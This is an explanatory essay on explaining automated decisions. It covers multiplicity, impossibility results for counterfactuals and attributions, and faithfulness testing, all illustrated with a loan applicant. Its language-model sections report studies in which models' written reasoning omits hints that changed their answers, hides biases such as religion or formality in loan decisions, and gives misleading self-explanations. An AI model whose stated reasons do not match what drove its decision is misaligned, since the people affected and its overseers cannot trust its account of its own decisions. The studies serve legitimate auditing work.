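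*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two measures of how much competing models disagree. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching to a single competing model. In the paper's example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and four models tie for the best accuracy because each is wrong about a different group. Any two of these models disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. But everyone gets a conflicting prediction from some model, so ambiguity is 100%.

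They applied the measures to eight American datasets on rearrest and missed court dates. The models were weighted sums, like the rule at Ana's bank, with error rates within one percentage point of the best model's. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the best-known dataset, which journalists at ProPublica compiled to investigate a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. When the task was to predict violent crime, 72.9% of African-American defendants got conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

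These figures probably overstate the problem for lending. When two models disagree about whether someone will repay, one of them must be wrong, so the number of people they disagree about can't exceed their combined errors. The COMPAS models were wrong about a third of the time, so two of them could disagree about as many as 66% of people. Two loan models that were each wrong about 5% of applicants could disagree about 10% at most, though a larger set of models could disagree about more people in total. A bank can check whether a model was wrong only for people it lent to.

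Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, compared models that predict whether prison inmates will reoffend. The models had different weights but similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and their predictions agreed far more often than they would in the worst case. So the existence of many good models doesn't show that many people's outcomes depend on which one is used. A company has to measure that on its own data. According to research reviewed in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), people close to the cut-off are the most likely to be affected by the choice of model.

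### What one method can and cannot guarantee

Better software might seem likely to settle on one best explanation eventually. Amgoud and Cooper show why it can't meet every reasonable demand. They state nine axioms, or conditions that one might want a counterfactual method to satisfy for every model and every person:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every decision gets at least one explanation |
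| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | People with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | The explanation cites only values the person has |
| Coreness | It cites only values that everyone with that decision has |
| Sceptical validity | Changing all the cited values to anything else, and nothing more, would change the decision |
| Novelty | The explanation cites only values the person does not have |
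| Strong validity | Anyone with the cited values gets a different decision |
| Weak validity | Giving this person the cited values, and changing nothing else, would change her decision |

They prove that a method that satisfies success cannot also satisfy any of these combinations:

- non-triviality and coreness
- feasibility and sceptical validity
- feasibility and weak validity
- novelty and strong validity
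- non-triviality, feasibility and novelty
- non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility
- non-triviality, equivalence and novelty

Some of these conflicts are obvious, since an explanation can't consist only of values Ana has and also only of values she lacks. The conflict between feasibility and sceptical validity is less obvious. An explanation that satisfied both would tell Ana which of her present values to change to get the loan, whatever she changed them to. No such explanation of her refusal exists, because the bank would still refuse her if her 2 years in the job became 1, her income fell and her debt rose. If the bank treated time in the job as a yes-or-no question, it could give such an explanation by saying that she would have got the loan but for having less than 5 years.

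Two useful combinations are possible. A method can satisfy success, novelty and weak validity, as ordinary counterfactual methods do. Or it can satisfy success, equivalence and strong validity, and give everyone the bank refuses the same list of profiles that guarantee a loan. At Ana's bank, one such profile would be an income of €60,000 with a debt of €8,000, which is enough regardless of time in the job. That profile fails novelty because Ana already owes €8,000.

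All seven impossible combinations include the success axiom, and a method that never explained anything would satisfy the other eight axioms. A standard that lets companies give no explanation when no good one exists would therefore avoid the conflicts, but it would leave people like Ana without an explanation.

Another theorem helps explain why the methods disagree. A method satisfies success, novelty and weak validity exactly when it is equivalent to ranking all possible answers, with the valid ones first, and returning whatever ranks highest. The spread-based and range-based distances give two such rankings. The axioms don't determine which to use, so someone has to choose.

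### Giving several explanations

Wachter and colleagues suggested that several varied counterfactuals may often help more than the single closest one. Ana's bank could list all three changes that would have got her the loan. This avoids the argument about scales, because the bank doesn't have to say which change is the smallest. It also gives Ana something else to try if her employer won't pay her more.

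Brughmans and colleagues object that a full list of explanations could overwhelm people and defeat the purpose of explaining. In the German loan data, the ten counterfactual methods together changed about 12 of the 20 features for an average applicant, and a complete answer would have to include them all.

One possible reply, from Amgoud and Cooper, is to tell people which of their present values stood in the way instead of listing every value that would have helped. In their example, a model chooses an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. The hot weather is enough to explain the choice of the beach, while a list of the alternatives that would rule out the beach has eight entries. But such explanations don't always exist, as Ana's case shows. It is more practical to give two or three counterfactuals that change different features and provide the rest on request. That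 keeps the letter short, although someone must still choose which two or three. Software can merge many counterfactuals into one, but someone must then choose the merging method, since different methods may also disagree.

Companies also object that several counterfactuals can reveal the model. Each of Ana's three changes is worth the same number of points, so she could use division to find the relative weight of every feature. A model with many interacting features would be much harder to reconstruct from three examples.

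### Fixing one method by rule

A regulator could instead require every lender to use the same method. Applicants with the same data at the same bank would then get the same explanation, and the bank couldn't switch methods to suit itself.

The rule would also have to specify the settings, including the distance, the random seed and any comparison group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) divides an applicant's shortfall among groups of features by comparing her with applicants who passed. The parts always add up exactly to the shortfall, but this shows only that they account for the comparison someone chose. US Regulation B lets the lender choose the comparison.

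It is also unclear which method a regulator should pick. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) observes that tests of the methods' accuracy disagree too, so testing them all may not show which one to require. The paper adds that the purposes of a US credit notice affect what the notice has to disclose, so a regulator would need to decide what the explanation is for before choosing a method. An arbitrary choice would make explanations consistent, but it wouldn't make the chosen explanation more useful to Ana than the others.

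Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, propose instead to reward the model during training when different attribution methods explain its predictions in the same way. This reduces conflicts between explanations, but agreement trained into a model is weaker evidence that the explanations are right than agreement that arises without such training.

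### Reporting the spread

Marx and colleagues argue that companies should report multiplicity as routinely as error rates. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes calculating an individual conflict ratio for each person, which measures how much competing models disagree about her case. Providers would give this ratio to deployers, who could judge whether the output for that person was reliable enough to use. For explanations, *XALIGN* similarly recommends marking features as uncertain when methods disagree about them.

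This is more useful to a bank or a regulator than to Ana. If a letter told her that half of all equally good models would have approved her, she still wouldn't know what to do differently, though she might ask whether the refusal should stand. The bank could use the same figure to decide to refer her file to a member of staff. As *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out, ambiguity is then the share of cases the model would leave undecided. If ambiguity were 44%, as in the COMPAS data, staff would have to decide nearly half the cases.

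Singh and Castillo instead give people the benefit of the doubt by assigning each inmate the lowest risk that any competing model predicts. A lender that did the same would approve both Ana and Eva. The policy is sensible if the models mostly agree, as theirs did. But a lender using the four models that each misjudge a different group of 25 would approve all 100 people, including the 50 who should be refused.

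Either use of the spread requires the company to find the competing models, which is hard. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models on the COMPAS data with standard software, they found an ambiguity of only 10%, compared with 44% when they searched all possible weighted sums. If a bank retrained its model a few times and saw little disagreement, it would therefore have only weak evidence that little disagreement existed.

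## Whether an explanation reports what the model did

The competing explanations of Ana's refusal were all true, but the bank could also send her a false one that she has no reason to doubt. Suppose it writes that it refused her because she has moved home too often. Ana has moved three times in four years and has heard that lenders dislike this, so she believes the explanation. But the bank's rule has no input for addresses.

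That letter is plausible, meaning it convinces its reader, but it is not faithful, because it doesn't match what the model computed. Faithfulness, which researchers also call correctness or fidelity, is a matter of degree.

Faithfulness is different from the model's accuracy, which is how often its predictions are right. If Ana would have repaid the loan, the rule's prediction was wrong, but her short time in the job is still a faithful explanation of the mistake.

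A faithful explanation can also be useless. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the example of an explanation that only repeats the model's output. "You scored 36" is faithful, but Ana can't do anything with it. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) finds that SHAP and LIME can similarly highlight features that would not help a refused applicant if she changed them. The false letter, though unfaithful, could help Ana by accident if staying at one address kept her in one job.

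### Testing an explanation against the model

Anyone who can run the model can start testing an explanation by changing the features it cites. If a tester sets Ana's number of house moves to zero, her score stays at 36, so the letter about moving was false. If the letter cites her time in the job, the tester changes it from 2 years to 5, and the score rises to 48.

The tester then changes the factors that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the bank claims that only time in the job mattered. Clearing Ana's debt also brings her score to 48, so the claim is false. If the bank instead cites income, debt and time in the job, the tester can change her address, age and sex without changing the score, so the explanation passes. A counterfactual doesn't have to pass this test, because it isn't meant to list everything that mattered.

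Researchers automate these tests for feature attributions. A deletion test removes features one by one, starting with the one ranked most important, and records how fast the output changes. An insertion test starts from an empty profile and adds the features back. Like attribution methods, these tests need a default value for a removed feature. For Ana's rule, the default could be zero or the average applicant's figure (€45,000 of income, €6,000 of debt or 5 years in the job).

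| Feature removed | Ana's score with zero instead | Ana's score with the average instead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income | −4 | 41 |
| Debt | **48** | 39 |
| Years in job | 28 | **48** |

If removed values are replaced with zeros, Ana gets the loan only when her debt is removed, so an explanation that cites her debt scores well. If they are replaced with averages, she gets it only when her time in the job is removed. A company could therefore pick the version of the test that favors its explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that results can depend on which outcome the model predicted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices like these and offers a checklist for reporting them.

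Removing a feature can also create a person who could not exist. Suppose a model also uses age, and the test changes a 24-year-old applicant's time in her job from 1 year to 15. She would have started at age 9. The developers' data included no such people, so her score is more or less arbitrary. It may change sharply even if the feature hardly matters for real applicants.

SHAP has the same weakness, because it also runs the model on mixtures of different people's data. Günther and colleagues take an extreme case in which two inputs are equal for every real person. Two models can then give every real person the same result but get different SHAP values, because SHAP also depends on how they treat unequal inputs. Some researchers avoid impossible inputs by retraining the model without the feature, but the retrained model is not the one that refused the applicant.

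Changing one feature at a time can miss a feature that has a backup. For example, a model might use the higher of two income figures, one from the application form and one from bank statements. If the two figures are equal, lowering only one of them doesn't change the score, so a tester who tried each in turn would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

In another test, called forward simulation, a person or a program sees the explanation but not the model, and predicts what the model will decide in new cases. Someone who reads that 5 years in the job would have been enough for Ana will correctly predict that the bank lent to Ben, who has 6. The same reader will probably predict that the bank refused Carla, who has only 4 years but got her loan partly because her debt is small. The letter was true, but it didn't include enough information to predict Carla's result.

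An unfaithful explanation can also predict a model's outputs well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives the example of models that predict whether people will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the American data. An explanation based on race could therefore match a model's predictions closely even if the model never used race.

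A high rate of agreement between an explanation and a model's decisions may mean little. If a bank approves 90% of applicants, the explanation "the bank approves everyone" is right 90% of the time, but it is wrong for every applicant who was refused and wants to know why.

### What an attribution cannot tell Ana

Even a correctly computed attribution may not answer the question that its reader has. Ana's SHAP value for time in the job was −12, and she would like to know whether another year would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attributions of this kind can't reliably answer such questions. Their theorem has four premises:

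1. The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between this person's output and the average output for a comparison group.
2. The method is linear. If a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its contribution were the whole model.
3. The model comes from a rich class, which can combine any behaviour near the person's own value with a simple bent line elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.
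4. Some of the comparison group have values outside the range of changes that the question is about.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the conditions on the method. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the person's input.

Someone might use the attribution to judge whether raising a feature would raise or lower the model's output. Her chance of being right may differ between the case where the output would rise and the case where it would fall. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if each chance is measured on the model where it is lowest, the two can't add up to more than 100%, a total she could reach by tossing a coin, with a 50% chance in each case.

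This is because, for any attribution and any behaviour near the person's value, some model in the class has both. For example, two banks might each give applicants an average of 20 points for time in the job and give Ana 8 for her 2 years, so her SHAP value is −12 at both. A third year would add 4 points at the first bank but subtract 4 at the second, perhaps because the second bank's model has learned that people often quit in their third year. The second bank gives enough extra points for longer service to keep its average at 20. Ana would take the −12 to mean that staying another year would raise her score, but that is true only at the first bank.

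This result covers the worst case, and attributions could be more reliable on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of very simple curves, the attribution had the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output, and whether the feature mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that use only inputs close to the person's own, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images.

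The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, as at Ana's bank, the attributions show how it behaves. The gradient, which is the model's slope at the person's values, is reliable for very small changes. Anyone with access to the model can also run it with changed inputs, and a bank that wants to tell Ana what a change would do should do this. Checking whether any of ten features matters might take about 20,000 runs, but answering Ana's question takes one, with 3 years in place of 2.

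Later work has extended the problem to other methods. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions about other cases that the decision alone left open, given what the reader already knows about the model. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth. (A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions.)

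Counterfactuals have a similar limit. Ana may know that 5 years would have been enough, but a complicated model might still refuse her at 5 years and a month. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the smallest change that would alter the decision is informative, because every smaller change would have failed, but a company that uses heuristic search can't guarantee that. Adding any finite number of SHAP explanations or ordinary counterfactuals doesn't help.

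This test is strict because it asks what a reader can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future research. But the test applies even if the company is completely honest, and it suggests a remedy. The bank could add a fact about the model to its letter, such as that more time in the job never lowers the score. Ana could then conclude that more than 5 years in the job would also have been enough.

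A ranking of features by importance can also change when the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order all at once. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. A lender that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income might find that each ranks first in about half of its retrained models. The paper recommends averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. That makes the ranking stable, but a single model refused the applicant, and the average may not match what that model computed.

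### Using a model that people can read

Rudin wants companies to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her main argument is that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would reproduce the original model, and the company wouldn't need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person who receives it can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

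*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view and recommends that experts verify a system's predictions instead of explaining them afterwards. Verification could show that a lending model usually works, but it wouldn't tell Ana why the model refused her.

Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model, which counterfactuals don't do. "3 more years would have been enough" can be entirely true of a black box, but it reveals almost nothing about the rest of the model. So a company can show all of a readable model, but for a black box it can offer only a small part of the truth or an approximation of the whole.

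Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, the American risk-scoring tool. She reports that three short rules predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, so if staff mistype 1% of them, over half the forms contain an error. The three rules also make it obvious that sex affects the prediction, which a defendant could challenge. But she concedes that a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell them.

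Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains that many outcomes are noisy. Loan repayment, for example, depends on events that no application form records. This noise produces the many equally accurate models behind predictive multiplicity, and some of them are likely to be simple. She doesn't extend this argument to images or language, where complex neural networks dominate.

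She calls anything that fits on a page "simple". That includes generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results. Ana's rule is one whose curves are all straight lines.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, treats it as well established that there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. Research from 2026 is more mixed. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) tested the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, on datasets for predicting an amount. It ranked above XGBoost, a popular black box that sums many decision trees, but still trailed other black boxes. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly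 on combinations of several features.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting amounts. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone repays, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would do best on it. So if a bank tries one readable model and it performs poorly, another may still perform well.

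The strongest evidence against Rudin comes from recent comparisons of models on tabular data. On *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, carefully tuned neural networks and boosted trees led at first. Tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train in advance and then apply to new tables, have since overtaken them. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduced one such model, which won about 92% of its match-ups when *TabAbax* (2026) compared 99 methods. Another, Kumo-Tabular, won about 95%.

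Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems. That claim is now harder to defend. But a win rate measures how often a model wins, not by how much, and the benchmark covers far more than lending. A bank that says it needs a black box should be able to show how much accuracy it would lose on its own applicants without one.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) objects that language models have already removed the choice in many fields, because nobody can replace one with a decision tree. He proposes using a language model to extract facts from documents and a readable network of probabilities to reason from them. The extraction step remains unsolved, and a language model's own account of its decisions raises separate problems.

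People can also give untruthful explanations of a readable model's decisions. Ana's bank uses about the simplest model possible and could still have sent her the letter about moving home.

### Whether more faithful explanations help people understand

Researchers often assume that people understand a model better when its explanations are more faithful. Baer and colleagues tested this by asking 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts. Each line wandered at random except for one stretch, where an added peak or valley determined the class. A heatmap highlighted part of the line as the supposed basis for the AI's choice.

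For one group, the highlighting covered the decisive stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that stretch. Participants practised on 20 charts, learning the AI's answer after each, then predicted its answers on 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
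|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Explanations that were 70% correct were clearly worse than fully correct ones and hardly better than those that were 55% correct. The difference between 100% and 85% correct is uncertain, since the data are compatible with a loss of 15 percentage points or with no loss.

Correct explanations did not help everyone. With full overlap, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the rest did little better than chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. The heatmap showed participants where to look, but they had to work out for themselves what mattered there.

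Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a partly wrong one is worse than none. The researchers also chose abstract charts so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Ana does know something about loans, which might help her recognise a bad reason, but that knowledge also made the false letter convincing.

Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell only to 40% when the explanations were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct, although participants' predictions were then close to guesses. A bank would therefore learn little about whether its letters were true by asking customers whether they had understood them.

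## Explaining decisions made by language models

Rudin's case for readable models doesn't extend to language. Suppose the employer that ranked Ana sixth replaces its software with a language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The employer gives the model her CV, the job description and an instruction to output "shortlist" or "reject". The model outputs "reject", and Ana asks why.

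The bank's rule had three inputs, so anyone could work out its counterfactuals by hand. A CV has hundreds of words and no fixed list of features, so the decision might have depended on a single word, a fact such as Ana's 2 years in the job, or a quality of the whole document, such as its formality. Unlike a scorecard, a language model can write out reasons for its answer. Those reasons take almost no effort to produce and read well, so an employer may be tempted to send them to Ana as they are.

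There is also no natural smallest edit to a text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between two texts by the difference in wording and by the difference in meaning, as estimated by another model. These measures can give different results. Changing "managed a team of two" to "managed a team of twelve" alters one word but substantially changes Ana's management experience. Putting her whole CV into plainer English alters most of the words but none of the facts. Nobody can check every CV she might have written, so an employer will rarely know whether an edit was the smallest that would have changed the decision.

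### One CV, 200 runs

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally uses these probabilities to pick one at random, so a model given the same CV twice can give different answers. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called the temperature, but answers from models that companies rent over the internet may still vary from run to run.

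Suppose a tester runs Ana's CV 200 times and the model shortlists it 110 times. Ana wonders whether her first name counted against her, so the tester changes it to Adam and runs the CV another 200 times. The model shortlists Adam 104 times. The rates are 55% and 52%, and the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.05

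The difference is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. Within two standard errors, the new name could lower the chance of being shortlisted by as much as 13 points or raise it by as much as 7, so the tester can't yet use the name to explain the decision. The tester would need about 2,200 runs of each version for a 3-point difference to be twice its standard error. If adding five years of experience to the CV got it shortlisted in 170 of 200 runs, the difference would be 30 points with a standard error of about 4, and 200 runs would be plenty.

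The employer ran Ana's CV through the model only once. She was rejected rather than shortlisted partly because that run happened to reject her, when another would probably have shortlisted her. Pointing to a change she could have made to her CV doesn't explain that difference. The employer could run each CV many times and follow the majority, or send close cases to a recruiter, but either would change how it makes the decision without explaining the one it already made.

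If the answer is the first thing the model writes, an operator with access to the probabilities can read the chance of "shortlist" directly, without repeated runs. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the answer depends on the particular reasoning it sampled, so the operator can estimate the overall rate only by running the model repeatedly.

A model's reasons vary from run to run, as its answers do. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that researchers testing whether a model's explanations are faithful shouldn't treat a single run as conclusive. Ana's 90 rejections might come with a dozen reasons, and an employer that saved only one run would send her whichever reason that run produced.

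### Counterfactuals that the model writes

The easiest way to get a counterfactual from a language model is to ask it for one. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this on tasks where they could work out the right answer. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. There were only 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers collected the model's prediction for every one and could find the nearest combination that changed the prediction. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and ran the altered case in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer couldn't influence the result. Two other tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

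When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the seven models usually gave one that changed the prediction, but the change they proposed was far larger than necessary. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the biggest house in the dataset, with every feature at its maximum, in 46% of cases. The equivalent for Ana would be a letter saying the employer would have shortlisted her if she had a doctorate and 30 years of experience.

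When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small, so an applicant who followed such advice would often be rejected again. In the income task, the share of counterfactuals that altered the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 15% matched the smallest sufficient change, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Neither unstable predictions nor poor arithmetic explains these failures. When the researchers reworded one task 50 times for one model, Llama 3.3, 91% of the failed counterfactuals still failed under every wording. The models trained to reason step by step could compare distances almost perfectly. But in 30 transcripts of one such model's reasoning, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer to the altered case, and it often wrote as if some other system had made the prediction. Telling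 it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Those models are now old. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had also found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals. There is some evidence that larger models do better. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This trend can't continue for long because the share can't exceed 100%. These ten models are also from older families, and the test was easier because nobody could check how close the edits were to the smallest possible.

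One of their results is a reason to be cautious about judging explanations by how sensible they look. When the researchers had a model name its main reasons before editing, the edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important, but they were less likely to change the model's answer.

A company doesn't have to accept the first counterfactual it gets. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) feeds information about each failed edit back to the model and asks it to try again. This struck a better balance between making edits that work and keeping them small than three existing methods did. In Ana's case, the employer could use the model to propose changes to her CV, then run each altered version enough times to see whether it does better. Those runs would provide the evidence, whether or not the model had any insight into its own behaviour.

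### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. An employer could save this text and treat it as the record of why the model rejected Ana.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to test questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them. Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

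Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, including some released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40% of cases for the worst model and 90% for the best. A model's training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how acknowledgment is judged. In earlier work on the same cases, Young had found that three ways of judging it gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

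A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. Young suspects that the models register the hint's influence and then suppress it. A more mundane possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of what a long chain of thought contains. Either way, Ana would be worse off if the employer sent her only the answer.

A model's written reasoning might not be what produced its decision, even if it is complete. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deletes one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and checks whether the answer changes. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the answer changed less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained them to reason by rewarding correct answers, depended much more on individual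 sentences. "Decorative" may be too harsh, because when the reasoning makes the same point twice, deleting either sentence doesn't change the answer, even if the model needed one of them.

### How far self-explanations help

These tests look for failures, and a source can leave things out and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps others to predict its next one. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would decide about a real patient who differed in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

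(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation would have reduced their error from 20% to 14%, a gain of 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models in the study, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

To test whether any sensible explanation of the same answer would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, or series of related models. Averaged by family, the gains were 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with the substitutes. Models therefore do seem to have some access to their own reasons that other models lack, but most of the benefit came from reasoning that another competent model could have guessed.

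Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Random variation between runs accounts for only some of the errors. For the two models where the researchers measured this variation, a predictor who knew the most likely answers could have achieved gains of 78% and 91%, compared with actual gains of about 35%.

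The two studies led by Mayne are compatible, although they appear to contradict each other. Someone who learns that a model gives weight to experience can predict its decisions better, even if neither she nor the model can identify how much experience would be enough. If the employer's model cites Ana's short time in her job, that reason is worth investigating, but a claim that 3 more years would have got her shortlisted needs to be tested.

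### Testing reasons by editing the input

Controlled edits can reveal factors that the reasoning omits, because the tester counts decisions and doesn't rely on anything the model writes about itself. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the process for hiring, loans and university admissions:

1. A language model reads 30 sample files and suggests factors that might matter, such as religion or formal writing.
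2. For each factor, it writes two versions of many files, one with the factor and one without.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. The researchers count the files where the two decisions differ. Random variation should flip decisions equally often in each direction, so a clear imbalance means that the factor had an effect.
5. Another model checks whether the reasoning in those cases cited the factor. If it did so no more than 30% of the time, the researchers count the factor as unmentioned.

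All seven models tested were influenced by factors that their reasoning did not mention. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12% of the responses where the decision had changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasoning treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would have seemed adequate in a letter to the applicant. Two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written formally or in good English.

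The edits are imperfect because a change meant to signal one thing may signal another. The researchers discarded 42% of the suggested factors because the edited files differed in other ways. They use the word "bias" only for a consistent effect on decisions and leave open whether the effect is unfair.

In hiring, most effects of names and other signs of sex or ethnicity were 3 to 5 points, about the size of the difference that 200 runs couldn't establish for Ana. Arcuschin and colleagues could detect effects this small because they pooled 1,336 CVs. A regulator would learn from this how the model treats names in general, but Ana would not learn whether her name changed the decision in her case.

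### A decision model with no randomness

An employer could avoid the randomness by using a typed decision model, a new kind of language model that writes no text and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Delaunay (2026) audited seven of these models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* and got identical results whenever he repeated a request. One run of each version of Ana's CV would then be enough to measure the effect of an edit exactly.

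Measuring the effect of deleting a word can still mislead. In one of Delaunay's test cases, a model gave a patient with a drooping face and slurred speech a 98.7% probability of needing immediate care. Deleting any single word changed that probability by less than one percentage point, because the remaining signs of a stroke were enough to keep it high. A method that ranks words by the effect of deleting each one therefore put "glasses" among the top five. SHAP, which tries many combinations of deletions, ranked "slurred" first.

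Delaunay also planted rules in the instructions, so that he knew which words mattered. When either of two words was enough to trigger a decision, 64% of the words that single deletions ranked highest were true triggers, compared with at least 97% for SHAP. But SHAP can't tell a rule that requires either word from one that requires both, since it gives the two words equal credit in each case. Four runs can settle this. Suppose Ana's CV lists a degree and a professional certificate, and a tester removes everything else that might matter:

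| What the CV keeps | Chance of shortlisting if either is enough | Chance of shortlisting if she needs both |
|---|---:|---:|
| Degree and certificate | 95% | 95% |
| Degree only | 93% | 10% |
| Certificate only | 93% | 10% |
| Neither | 8% | 8% |

The tester adds the first and last rows and subtracts the middle two. The result is −83 points if either qualification is enough and +83 if Ana needs both. In Delaunay's tests, the sign was right at least 98% of the time. The sign matters to Ana because a list that gives equal weight to her degree and her certificate doesn't tell her whether losing one would have hurt her.

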